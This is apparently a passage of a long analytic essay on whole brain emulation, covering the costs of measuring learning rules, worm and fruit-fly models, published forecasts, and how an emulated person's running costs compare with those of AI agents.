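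The rough costs below assume that an experiment costs $30–100 in materials and microscope time, plus equipment, and that a simulation costs $20,000 to $2 million.

| Number of measurements | By experiment | By simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | $5 million | $200 million to $20 billion |
| 1 million | $100 million | $20 billion to $2 trillion |
| 100 million | $5–10 billion | $2 trillion or more |

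Simulation takes so much computing time because molecules move quickly and learning is slow. When Bartol and colleagues simulated one chain of reactions in a single dendritic spine, a tiny bump on a neuron where a synapse sits, ten seconds of biological time took about ten days on one computer. An hour would take ten years, and a model with all the relevant reactions might take 10 to 100 times longer. Better algorithms could shorten simulations a great deal, but cultured neurons will always need a month or more to mature.

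Nobody knows which row of the table applies. A million measurements might be enough if each type of neuron follows its own fixed learning rules, but 100 million might not be if the rules depend on the surrounding cells and chemicals. Measuring the rules would be a small part of the cost of emulating a person at the low end, and would cost more than the cheaper scans at the high end.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

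These plans assume that if researchers characterise the brain's parts and connect them as the map shows, the right behaviour will emerge. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Steven Byrnes (2023) argues that this is unlikely to work. He thinks scientists will have to find out what each part of the brain is for.

One of his examples concerns breastfeeding. While a baby suckles, neurons that produce the hormone oxytocin fire together in a burst every few minutes, and each burst releases a pulse of the hormone that makes the breast eject milk. Someone who knows this can spend an afternoon writing a program that produces the pulses. Gareth Leng's group and others spent decades trying to reproduce them with a model of the neurons themselves. The model that succeeded, in 2008, had to include chemicals that the neurons release from their dendrites, the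 branches that normally receive signals. These researchers knew which behaviour they were trying to reproduce, whereas a team copying a brain without that knowledge would not know that a pulse was missing.

Another example is that animals learn to avoid a food that made them sick, though the sickness may come hours after the meal. Adaikkan and Rosenblum found that a new taste sets off two chemical changes in certain neurons. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes later, and one lasts about three hours and the other about eight. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds could not make sense of measurements from these cells. Byrnes also points to receptors that start long chains of reactions inside a cell and can alter almost anything about it, including how it learns. He cites evidence that neurons store some information in their nuclei, by changing which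 genes are active.

Byrnes doubts that neurons come in few enough kinds to make describing them easier than understanding everything that their circuits do. He estimates that the brain has at most a few thousand functional parts to understand, since about 20,000 genes have to specify both the brain and the rest of the body, and he suspects that the list of odd cells and synapses is about as long. If he is right, copying the brain without understanding it saves no work, and it gives up the main advantage of understanding, which is knowing what can safely be left out.

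davidad's defence of direct copying, in the 2023 discussion, starts from speed. People can react in a fraction of a second, so each neuron along the way must respond faster still. Chemicals can't diffuse far in that time, except across the tiny gap at a synapse. Everything else must be electrical, and voltages in tissue exist only across membranes. So the processing behind a thought must take place in membranes and synapses, and a scan can ignore most of the chemistry inside cells. He makes a partial exception for glia, and gives about a 30% chance that they will be an obstacle.

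To check whether something was missing, the participants suggest testing the whole process on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a dish. Researchers can record all of an organoid's activity, then slice it, scan it and check whether the model predicts what they recorded. Sandberg suggests a test that needs no tissue. Researchers would take an artificial network that does a known calculation, disguise it as a scan of biological neurons, and see whether the software can recover the calculation. One participant worried that a team could still adjust the settings of a wrong model indefinitely and keep getting better fits.

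The speed argument is persuasive about fast reactions, but much of what people value in a mind takes longer. Commenters pointed out that learning to do something new takes hours or weeks and changes the synapses. davidad agreed that any upload made by a process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. The commenters then considered an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist uploaded just before the exam, without the learning rules. One participant guessed that this frozen emulation would do about as well as the student. Another replied that the important learning had happened in the months of practice beforehand. A frozen copy of a great physicist, this participant argued, would know a lot of string theory but couldn't write the next groundbreaking paper.

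Byrnes hasn't shown that direct copying is impossible, because each of his examples is something that researchers did eventually discover, and a model can include it once they have. But his examples are mostly about slow processes, which davidad's argument doesn't cover, and a person competing with AI systems would need to keep learning. Both men want researchers to map a human brain, whichever of them is right about the next step. Byrnes says he would prefer direct copying to work, because an upload that nobody understood would be hard to tamper with. People who understood one could enlarge its cortex or replace its motives with a drive to raise a company's share price.

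### The worm

White and colleagues published the neural wiring of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, in 1986. The work took some 15 years, much of it spent tracing neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens, and they had to combine sections from several worms. Researchers have since produced about ten more maps from individual worms, and some connections differ even between genetically identical animals.

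Modellers have tried to turn the map into a working simulation since the 1990s. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, simulates the worm's neurons, muscles and body, and the simulated worm can crawl. Experimenters have measured only a few of the real worm's ion channels directly, so the project took many values from other species. Signals in the model also run only from the neurons to the body, so the neurons receive no sensory feedback.

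BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, closes that loop. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) describes it as a detailed model of the circuit that links sensation to movement, connected to a simulated body and surroundings. The virtual worm moves in a realistic zigzag, but its synapses never change, so it can't learn anything. A real worm learns to approach smells it has met with food and to avoid others.

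The delay in emulating the worm is discouraging because it has so few neurons and they are so well mapped. The delay is partly because few people have worked on the problem and the tools for recording and stimulating the worm's neurons are fairly new. Even now, a typical recording covers about 150 neurons in the head, half the worm's total, for 16 minutes.

### The fly

In 2024 the FlyWire project completed a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. The same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley turned it into a model made of simple threshold neurons. The number of synapses in a connection sets its strength, and software estimates from the brain images whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. Every neuron has the same threshold and timing because nobody can measure these for each cell, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по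 карте его связей?* (2026) in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука.

The model does surprisingly well for something so simple. When the researchers switch on its sugar-tasting neurons, activity spreads through the network to a motor neuron that extends the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The model also identified the neurons in between, and when the team activated those cells in living flies, some of the predictions held and others failed. News reports give the model's accuracy as 91% or 95%, but the research covered feeding and grooming, so neither number measures how much of a fly's behaviour the model captures.

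In March 2026, Eon Systems, a start-up where Shiu is a senior scientist, connected the model to a virtual body and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video shows the fly walking, cleaning itself and drinking. In Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross claims that this is the first whole-brain emulation to close the loop from perception to action. Eon reused the 2024 brain model and added the link between brain and body. It had not released the code for that link at the time of the announcement, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

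That link matters because the FlyWire map stops at the neck. Motor neurons in the nerve cord control a fly's legs, and the scan did not include the cord. Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* reports the team's explanation that the system connects signals from the brain to patterns of movement that already exist in the body model. So the brain model may help determine when the fly walks, but it doesn't work out how to move six legs. It also has no learning rules. This is not even a minimal brain emulation by the definition that Zanichelli, Shiu and their co-authors had published six months earlier.

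A better map followed on 3 September 2026, when the Janelia research campus and Google Research released MaleCNS, which covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord. According to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (*全球首个雄性果蝇完整神经连接图发布，数字果蝇进入游戏世界*, 2026), the map includes over 166,000 neurons of nearly 11,700 types, and researchers can use it to follow a signal from the senses to the muscles. Two days later Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, showed a version connected to the game *Minecraft*. Other programmers soon had digital flies playing *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*, and Webb (2026) reports hundreds of such demonstrations in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*.

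Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the code behind as many of these demonstrations as he could find. He concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly and that most of the demonstrations lack a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly in the title appears to play a game in which the player slices blocks in time to music. Its creator acknowledged that it had trained on a single song and couldn't play others. It also made little use of visual input. Pinheiro (2026), in *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft*, agrees that this is not mind uploading, but sees it as an early step toward turning brains into running software. He may well be right, but a game score is poor evidence for this, because a programmer who can train the connections into and out of the network can get almost any network to play, including one with the wrong wiring. Shiu's test, in which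 a model's prediction about a specific neuron is checked in a living fly, is much harder to pass by accident.

### The mouse and the human

Nobody had completed a mouse connectome by early 2026. The largest finished piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 0.2% of the brain, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. People have proofread only a small part of it. Projects under way aim for ten cubic millimetres.

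| Animal | Neurons | Share of the brain mapped | Most neurons recorded at once | What models reproduce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm | 302 | All | About half | Crawling and simple responses |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 in the female brain | All | Tens of thousands | Parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% | About 1 million | Activity in some regions |
| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% | A tiny, local sample | Overall activity, with invented wiring |

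Emulating a mouse brain is limited by missing data rather than by computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model of one would need only one or two terabytes of memory, which a small group of GPUs could supply. The gap between mapping and recording will also widen in larger animals, because technicians can map dead tissue at any pace, while recordings have to keep up with a living brain and reach its deepest parts. The larval zebrafish may therefore be the most useful animal for learning how wiring relates to activity. It is small and transparent enough that researchers have recorded activity in about 80% of its brain, and they are now proofreading maps of its wiring.

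### Digital twins

Some researchers record an animal's neurons instead of mapping their wiring. They make the recordings while the animal watches or does something, then train an artificial neural network to predict them. These models are often called digital twins, and Stanford has an initiative to build them. Simeon and colleagues took a similar approach with recordings from 284 worms. Their best networks could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds without information about what the worm was sensing.

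A commenter on Byrnes's essay proposed going much further. Researchers would raise mice in a laboratory full of cameras and sensors and train a network to make a virtual mouse behave exactly like each real one. A second network would then learn to predict the first one's settings from brain scans, so that a scan of a new mouse would be enough to produce a virtual copy of it. The commenter argues that behaviour carries traces of the process that produced it, and that with enough varied data a network will recover much of that process without anyone having to know what any receptor does.

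A digital twin is a simulation in the sense used here, because it is trained to match the recordings, not their causes. It can still be very useful. A neuroscientist can show a twin of the visual cortex a million pictures in a day and then test the most interesting ones on the animal. But the twin may not match the brain in situations unlike those in its training data, a problem davidad and Thiergart both raised when the 2023 discussion turned to networks that imitate neural activity. Sandberg was more hopeful, because the simplest way to imitate something in enough different situations may be to work the same way.

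In a digital twin meant to copy a particular person, any memory that left no trace in the recordings would be a guess. A language model trained on someone's diary has the same weakness.

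## When could the first human emulation run?

Published forecasts for the first human emulation range from the late 2040s to about 2125. Most forecasts of AGI are earlier, so an emulation is unlikely to come first. But if AI systems did most of the research, an emulation might follow AGI by only one to three years. A shorter gap is very unlikely, because growing cells, testing on animals and imaging a brain all take time, however capable the AI is.

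Earlier predictions about brain simulation have gone badly. The neuroscientist Henry Markram promised in a 2009 lecture that a computer would simulate a human brain within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. The EU's Human Brain Project took up related goals in 2013, with a budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, credits this line of work with useful tools and data but says several of the original goals proved harder to reach than expected.

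### Sandberg's model and the year 2064

The date people quote most often is 2064. Some credit it to the 2008 roadmap, but it comes from the model that Sandberg published in 2014. The model is a program that invents 100,000 possible futures by drawing random values for six things:

- the level of detail an emulation needs, centred on models of a cell's electrical behaviour, which determines the computing power required;
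- the budget for the computer, from $1 million to $1 billion;
- the future price of computing, from curves fitted to past prices that eventually level off;
- the year in which serious work on scanning begins, at any point in the following 30 years;
- the time needed to develop the scanner, typically around ten years;
- the time needed to turn scans into working models, which varies much more.

In each future, an emulation arrives once the computer, the scanner and the neuroscience are all ready. Among the successful futures, only 2.4% have one before 2040, a quarter by 2053, half by 2064 and three-quarters by 2080.

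These dates leave out the one-fifth of futures in which computers never become powerful enough. Including those futures moves the year by which half of all futures have an emulation to the early 2070s. If the model uses an older record of computer prices, the median for successful futures is 2059, but 51% of all futures never succeed. Sandberg says that the model mostly combines his own guesses, and that there may be no way to estimate how long the neuroscience will take.

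One of the model's inputs, hardware, can now be checked. Hardware was the last requirement met in 56% of the successful futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. A billion dollars, the top of Sandberg's budget range, already buys roughly enough chips for the 20,000-H100 emulation. If that level of detail is enough, hardware is no longer the obstacle, and futures held up by scanning or neuroscience tend to finish earlier. But the model is centred on the roadmap's level 5, which needs thousands of times more arithmetic than those chips can do, so hardware could still be the last requirement met.

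### Schons's estimate

Max Schons, who led the 2025 survey of the field, gives a more optimistic estimate in his essay for Asimov Press, based on technical trends and conversations with more than 50 researchers. He expects a well-validated emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a larval zebrafish's, in three to eight years. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

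He says the costs could easily be ten times higher than his estimates, and that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human emulation 20 to 50 years longer. The first human emulation could therefore run anytime from the late 2040s to the end of the century.

The budget is also hard to reconcile with his estimate for the wiring map alone. He extrapolates from present equipment costs that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion. To map a human brain for $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall from about $100 to one cent. That cost has halved roughly every five years since the first worm map. At that rate, it would take another 70 years to reach one cent, and about 43 years to fall far enough for a $30 billion map. The late 2040s are possible only if costs fall much faster than they have so far, as Schons expects them to once software takes over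 the proofreading.

The emulations Schons forecasts would also fall short of what the reply to AI's advantages requires. He expects the first ones to be generic, because researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many brains. He includes learning among the necessary components, but calls the transfer of a whole identity a further step up "the speculation ladder".

### What neuroscientists expect

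The latest of the three dates comes from a survey of 312 neuroscientists that Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie ran between August and October 2024 (*What are memories made of?*, 2025). The median respondent expected an emulated worm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125.

Most respondents came from a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, and 33 were specialists in how the brain stores memories. Only 7% of the conference group and 12% of the specialists replied, despite the offer of $20 or $75. People interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply, though it isn't obvious whether that would make the estimated dates earlier or later. The survey closed before Google released its newest tracing software.

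The respondents disagreed about whether emulation from a preserved brain is possible at all, and their median estimate of the probability was about 40%. When asked whether anyone could theoretically recover at least some long-term memories from such a brain, they gave answers that clustered around 10% and 75%. The survey suggests that many neuroscientists are less sure about human emulation than the scientists described in Muir's Allen Institute article, *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, which reports that scientists now see it as a matter of when, not if.

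| Forecast | Method | What counts as success | First human emulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandberg | Random draws for hardware, scanning and neuroscience | One scanned brain, reproduced function for function at human speed | 2064, with half of successful cases between 2053 and 2080 |
| Schons | Trends and expert interviews | A generic human brain that behaves realistically | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
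| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | Survey of neuroscientists | A whole brain emulation, discussed as a test of whether stored memories can be recovered | About 2125 |

Some of the disagreement probably comes from these different standards. None of the three forecasts is for a frozen emulation, which might come sooner, and a particular brain's memories are central only in the survey. Creating an upload who keeps both the original's memories and the ability to learn is harder than anything for which Schons gives a date.

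### The cost of mapping a mouse

The mouse is the next large test. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust expected mapping a mouse connectome to take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars. Schons now describes a route that would take about five years and cost $100 million.

Proofreading accounts for most of the difference. Google's PATHFINDER software reduces the human work about 80-fold, according to Schons, which would cut Wellcome's $7–21 billion to roughly $90–260 million. Imaging with electron microscopes would still cost $200–300 million, bringing the total to $290–560 million. Expansion microscopy and protein barcodes would have to provide the remaining savings. In the same essay, Schons puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and later ones in the tens of millions. The higher figure looks safer until these methods have been tried together.

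Others expect the work to take longer than five years. The McGovern Institute at MIT reports that researchers think a mouse brain map is 10 to 15 years away. The US National Institutes of Health has a programme that aims to scan a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Schons's five years is better read as an estimate of what a project might achieve with full funding than as a forecast.

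### A very small field

A shortage of money and people is a large part of the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues think fewer than 500 people work on emulation directly, and probably no more than 5,000 even counting overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. In a memo, djbinder guesses that funding specifically for emulation is in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, and puts global spending on AI research and development at $100–200 billion, thousands of times as much.

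*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates that emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. By djbinder's figures, that is several years of the whole field's budget. One data set that combines activity and wiring from a single larval zebrafish has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Funding on the scale AI receives could bring all these dates forward, but djbinder doubts anyone will provide it before AGI arrives.

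### Which comes first?

In Hanson's 1994 scenario, uploads arrived before AI because programming intelligence looked so difficult. He later told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that emulation is attractive because its builders need not understand why the whole brain works. But developers can also build AI without a theory of how thinking works, by training language models on huge amounts of text, and they could start doing so long before anyone could scan a brain.

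Forecasts for AGI vary widely, partly because forecasters mean different things by it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND review of these forecasts, mostly drafted by language models and checked by researchers. It defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, while prediction markets and models based on trends in computing centre on the 2030s.

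AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a slower forecast. Their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. They gave 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Sandberg's model gives a rough probability of emulation by each date, assuming that emulation is possible and that AI does not speed it up.

| Date for AI | Who expects it | Chance that a human emulation comes first |
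| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 to 2030 | Some leaders of AI companies | Close to zero |
| 2030s | Prediction markets and computing trends | Below 3% |
| 2047 | Median AI researcher, for AI that outperforms humans at every task | About 10–15% |
| 2116 | Median AI researcher, for full automation of labour | About 90% |

The last row is weak evidence that emulation could arrive before AI, because full automation requires businesses to adopt AI for every job, and AI able to do the work could exist decades earlier. In the third row, emulation would arrive at about the same time as AI in Schons's best case, but almost 80 years later by the neuroscientists' median. In every row, an emulation of a particular person that can learn is even less likely to arrive first.

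Steven Byrnes argued in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023) that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could also build AI that works like a brain. Somebody would probably build that AI first, since it wouldn't require reproducing one person's memories. So even if AI stalled and neuroscience advanced quickly, emulation might still arrive after brain-like AI. Someone who works on connectomics at Princeton replied that a mouse connectome within a decade was "somewhat optimistic", and agreed that AGI would arrive well before emulation.

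### If AI builds the emulation

All three emulation forecasts could be far too late if AGI arrives soon and takes over the research, a case djbinder considers in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. Very capable AI could quickly design the experiments, trace the neurons and write the software, but it would still have to wait for four kinds of physical work.

Cultured neurons need one to three months to mature before researchers can use them to measure learning rules. AI could choose better experiments but could not make the cells mature much faster.

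Since nobody can scan the same brain twice, djbinder would want at least one complete mouse emulation before a human one. He assumes that each round of building, testing and correcting would take at least two months.

**Chemical preparation.** Technicians or robots would cut the human brain into about 1.2 million one-millimetre cubes. Gelling, swelling and staining each cube would take four or five days, and djbinder estimates at least several weeks for the whole brain.

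**Imaging.** By the memo's count, about 16,000 fast microscopes could image the brain in a year, or 64,000 in three months.

The order matters because the mouse trial is of little use until there are learning rules to test, and a careful team would not slice a person's brain until the mouse trial had worked. djbinder concludes that the whole process would take about six months if nearly everything went right and someone spent around $10 billion on equipment, but that over a year is more realistic. The fast column below shows one way to get six months from the memo's figures. The slower column allows for a second batch of neurons, three rounds with mice and a year of imaging.

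| Step | Fast | Slower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grow neurons and measure learning rules | 1 month | 6 months |
| Build and test a mouse emulation | 2 months | 6 months |
| Prepare and image the human brain | 3 months | 12 months |
| Total | 6 months | 24 months |

The fast schedule depends most on the microscopes. It needs 64,000 of them by the fourth month, which is more than a century's output at the current rate of a few hundred research microscopes of the relevant kinds each year. djbinder points out that these are fairly simple instruments and that factories could build them during the earlier steps. That is believable for a project lasting several years, but much less so for one that starts from nothing and has three months to find the lasers, cameras and lenses.

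More staining would make this worse. Recording 20 kinds of protein would take about four passes through the microscope, so imaging would take a year instead of three months unless the project used around 256,000 microscopes. The plan also combines fast microscopes with the most detailed expansion method, and that combination is untested. After imaging, software would have to join 1.2 million swollen cubes back into one brain by following nerve fibres across many of the cuts.

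The memo overstates how much laboratory space the expanded cubes would need. It gives the width of an expanded cube as 16 centimetres, but a one-millimetre cube enlarged 16-fold is only 1.6 centimetres wide. The 6,500 cubes in preparation at any time during a year-long scan would contain about 27 litres of gel rather than the memo's 25 to 30 cubic metres, so space would not be a constraint.

Checking the result also takes time, and the schedule allows little time for it. Testing whether an emulated person could learn normally for a year would take four months at three times human speed, and a serious fault might mean correcting the learning rules and starting again. The researchers could not compare the emulation's behavior with the original person's, because the original would be dead.

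The schedule could shorten if AI found much faster ways to simulate the molecules in a synapse, because researchers might then need few cultured neurons. A team willing to take more risks could also start scanning donated brains before the mouse trial finished, and discard the scans if they had missed something. djbinder estimates that work done before AGI would save only about two weeks if AGI came in three years, and three months if it came after 20 years and $3 billion of research.

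Schons doubts that progress would be this fast. He expects AI to speed up some steps enormously, but he doubts that the gains will multiply through dozens of interdependent steps, each of which could go wrong. He doesn't say how AGI would change his dates. The first human emulation seems at least as likely to run two or three years after AGI as one year after it, and even one year would be a long wait unless AI development had been halted in the meantime.

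### Would the research bring AI sooner?

If AI is likely to arrive before emulation, supporters of emulation might want to fund it more heavily. Critics reply that this funding could speed up AI instead. The Effective Altruism Forum essay opposing emulation research calls such research harmful by default, even though a finished emulation would be a great benefit.

The essay argues that scientists will be able to emulate pieces of a brain long before they can emulate a person, because some parts and processes are much easier to measure than others. A piece might be an accurate long-term model of one neuron, or the method by which the cortex learns. AI companies will use any pieces that are powerful, and if none are, the project has not come very far. The essay therefore predicts that the research will do harm until it is almost finished, and that it will probably stall before then.

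Machine learning could add to the problem. Researchers who cannot measure some process in the brain may train a neural network to substitute for it. A substitute that works is easier to find than one that works as a human brain does, so each substitute could make the system more capable and less human. A single secret project might avoid leaking its discoveries, but the author thinks secrecy is unlikely to last through so many years of difficult research.

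Byrnes shares the worry about learning algorithms but wants more connectomics. He thinks the cortex learns nearly everything it knows, so a map of its connections would mostly record what one brain has learned and would reveal little about how it learned. But he thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits, some of which produce human social instincts, and that a wiring map would help a great deal in working those out. He would like researchers to understand these drives before anyone works out the cortex, so that people who build brain-like AI know how to give it something like compassion. A stock of complete human brain maps would also give emulation a chance of arriving soon after brain-like AI. The harmful-by-default essay accepts, without much confidence, that connectomics may be an exception.

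djbinder tries to put a number on the effect. Suppose neuroscience accounts for 3% of AI progress, and that $100 million is about 7% of what the world spends in a year on the relevant neuroscience. The money then buys 7% of 3%, or 0.21%, of a year's AI progress, which is about 0.8 days. The memo's low and high estimates are 0.2 and 4 days. In support of the 3%, it lists the main advances behind modern AI and finds only two that neuroscience strongly influenced, the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks used for images. Both date from before 1990.

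The estimate is sensitive to the spending figure. Elsewhere the memo puts basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year, which would make $100 million a 20% share and raise the estimate to two days. More seriously, the calculation treats emulation research as average neuroscience, but critics argue that it aims directly at the mechanisms that make brains intelligent. djbinder also considers a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience makes a discovery that advances AI by five years. On that assumption, $100 million brings AI forward by about two and a half days. If emulation research were ten times as likely as other neuroscience to make the discovery, the figure would be nearly a month.

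An average loss of a few days may also include a small chance of losing several years. That chance matters most if AI progress stalls and developers need an idea from the brain, and much less if they reach AGI by improving existing systems, which owe little to recent neuroscience. In that case the research does little harm, but it also does little to help emulation catch up, since djbinder estimates that the same $100 million would bring the first human emulation forward by about nine days.

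## Would emulations keep pace with the AI systems of their day?

Emulations would probably not keep pace with the AI systems of their day. An emulated person on 20,000 H100s would cost $40,000 an hour, and the same chips could run well over a thousand copies of a large AI model. Engineers might compress the emulation, but they would have to drop more than 99% of the detail about its synapses to bring its cost down to a skilled human's pay. Nobody knows whether the result would still be the same person. Emulations have a better chance of mattering if governments halt AI development.

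### The price of an hour's thought

At $2 an hour for each chip, running the emulation for an hour costs $40,000. At human speed, that buys one hour of thought. At five times human speed, the most that djbinder expects in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, it buys five hours at $8,000 each. The table compares these costs with those of a skilled professional at $200 an hour and an AI model on the same chips.

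| Worker | Cost per hour | Compared with a skilled human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emulation at human speed | $40,000 | 200 times |
| Emulation at 3 times human speed | $13,300 per subjective hour | 67 times |
| Emulation at 5 times human speed | $8,000 per subjective hour | 40 times |
| Skilled human | $200 | 1 |
| One copy of a large AI model on 8 to 16 chips | $16–32 | About a tenth |

These prices leave out sleep and rest. An emulated person who worked eight of every 24 subjective hours would cost $24,000 per working hour, even at five times human speed.

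The last row comes from djbinder's assumption that one copy of a large AI model occupies 8 to 16 H100s. The chips for one emulated person could therefore run 1,250 to 2,500 copies. But each copy of the model can serve many conversations at once, and emulated people can't share chips in this way. If the model's weights take up 400 of the 640 gigabytes on eight chips, and each conversation needs another 5 gigabytes for its own working notes, then 48 conversations fit on eight chips. At that rate, 20,000 chips could hold 120,000 conversations at about 33 cents an hour each. The exact number depends on the model and the length of the conversations, but 2,500 is far too low an estimate of how many jobs the chips could do at once.

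Larger models would narrow the gap. djbinder suggests the leading models of 2028 to 2030 might need 100 or more chips per copy, which would reduce the count to about 200, again before any sharing.

Another of djbinder's comparisons is less convincing. A 2,000-word memo takes an AI model about 3,000 tokens, the units AI companies charge for, and costs a few cents. An emulated person would need several hours, so djbinder puts the emulation's cost at around a million times the AI's. By the same method, a human professional who spends four hours on the memo costs roughly ten thousand times as much as the AI, yet companies still pay people to write. The comparison leaves out the model's reasoning, failed drafts and any difference in quality.

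A simpler argument is that emulation will probably arrive after AGI, and businesses won't use AGI widely unless it does mental work for roughly human wages or less. If so, emulations will start out tens to hundreds of times more expensive than the AI of their day. If the price of computing halved every two years, an emulation would cost the same as a $200 professional after 11 to 15 years. But the AI would get cheaper at the same rate, so the emulation would still be just as many times more expensive than the AI.

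### What AI copies already do

Anthropic runs copies of its AI model Claude as agents, which work through tasks by themselves using tools such as a code editor. In August 2026, about 30,000 of these agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Emulating 30,000 people would take 600 million H100s, six times the world's projected stock at the end of 2027, while 30,000 AI conversations would fit on 5,000 H100s under the sharing assumptions above.

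The agents don't do the work of 30,000 researchers, though. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development that month, where "led" means that it did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. None of the work was fully autonomous. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much code as they used to, but staff estimate that their output has risen only about fourfold. People still review the code and can't keep up.

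In one experiment, nine AI agents worked in parallel on a research problem with a measurable score. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents closed 97% of the gap measured by the score after 800 hours of combined work, while two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. The agents cost about $18,000 in total, or about $22 an hour each. Two people working 40 hours each at $200 an hour would cost slightly less, at $16,000, while $18,000 would run an emulated person for 27 minutes.

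AI agents are particularly well suited to problems with a clear score, because they can try one idea after another and see at once whether each worked. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that Claude matches skilled people at well-specified experiments but lags behind them in judgement. An emulated expert might therefore still be better at choosing which problem to work on, but so would the living expert, at a small fraction of the cost.

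### Why an AI has no single speed

Every part of an emulated brain runs on the same clock, so one number describes its speed. At three times human speed, the person reads, remembers and worries three times as fast. An AI model's speed can't be compared with a person's in this way, because the model doesn't go through the same steps.

Suppose a model writes 50 words a second and a person types 40 words a minute. The model produces text 75 times faster. But it may have to write out reasoning that the person does silently, and if it writes 20 words of reasoning for every word it keeps, it is less than four times faster. It can read a book in seconds, thousands of times faster than a person can. If it then has to run a program that takes an hour, that step takes the model as long as it would take a person.

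An AI system may also fail at a task. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people take. According to The Next Web, Claude Opus 4.6 can handle 12-hour tasks, and METR's figure for the later Claude Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours. Neither figure measures how fast the model works. Speed doesn't help with a task that a model can't do at all. If a model took one hour over a task that takes a person 16 hours and succeeded half the time, it would need two attempts on average to succeed, and someone would have to work out which attempt was right.

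The comparison with emulations therefore depends on the work. An emulation at three times human speed might finish ahead of an AI that kept making mistakes on a long and unfamiliar problem. That advantage lasts only as long as the AI's weakness, which can disappear quickly. Anthropic gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly perfect scores 15 months later. If AGI takes one to three years to build the first emulation, AI will have at least that long to improve before the emulated person starts work.

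### Making an emulation smaller

To match a $200 professional at human speed, an emulation would have to fit on 100 chips, which together hold 8 terabytes. djbinder estimates that describing a synapse's connection, strength, type and position takes about 100 bits, or about 2 petabytes for the whole brain. Eight terabytes allows less than half a bit per synapse, so an emulation of that size can't list the brain's synapses and would need a more compact description of what they do.

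Simpler neuron models wouldn't achieve this. Modellers could run a detailed model of one cell, or record a real one, and train a simple model to give the same output for the same inputs. The training data would be easy to collect, because researchers could work on one type of cell at a time and would need only seconds or minutes of activity from each. But the emulation would still have just as many synapses to store, so it would need about as many chips as before.

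Distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, here the full emulation, could go further. One version would replace the brain region by region. Engineers would record every spike entering and leaving a region such as the visual cortex while the emulation ran, then train an artificial network to turn the same inputs into the same outputs. An hour of running the emulation would cost $40,000 and, at one spike per neuron per second, produce about 310 trillion spikes across the brain, all usable as training data.

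Whether this works depends on how cleanly the brain divides into regions. Regions constantly exchange signals, so a small error in one replacement would alter the inputs to the others and might grow as their signals return. The replacements would also have to change with experience as the originals do. A network trained on a week of activity in someone's visual cortex may imitate it well that week but less accurately later.

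Replacing a few convenient regions wouldn't save enough, either. If engineers replaced half of the brain's synapses with something that needed no chips, the emulation would still need 10,000 chips. Replacing the cerebellum would save even less, because it has only about 3.5% of the brain's synapses, although it contains most of the neurons. To fit the emulation on 100 chips, engineers would have to compress nearly everything, including the regions that hold the person's memories.

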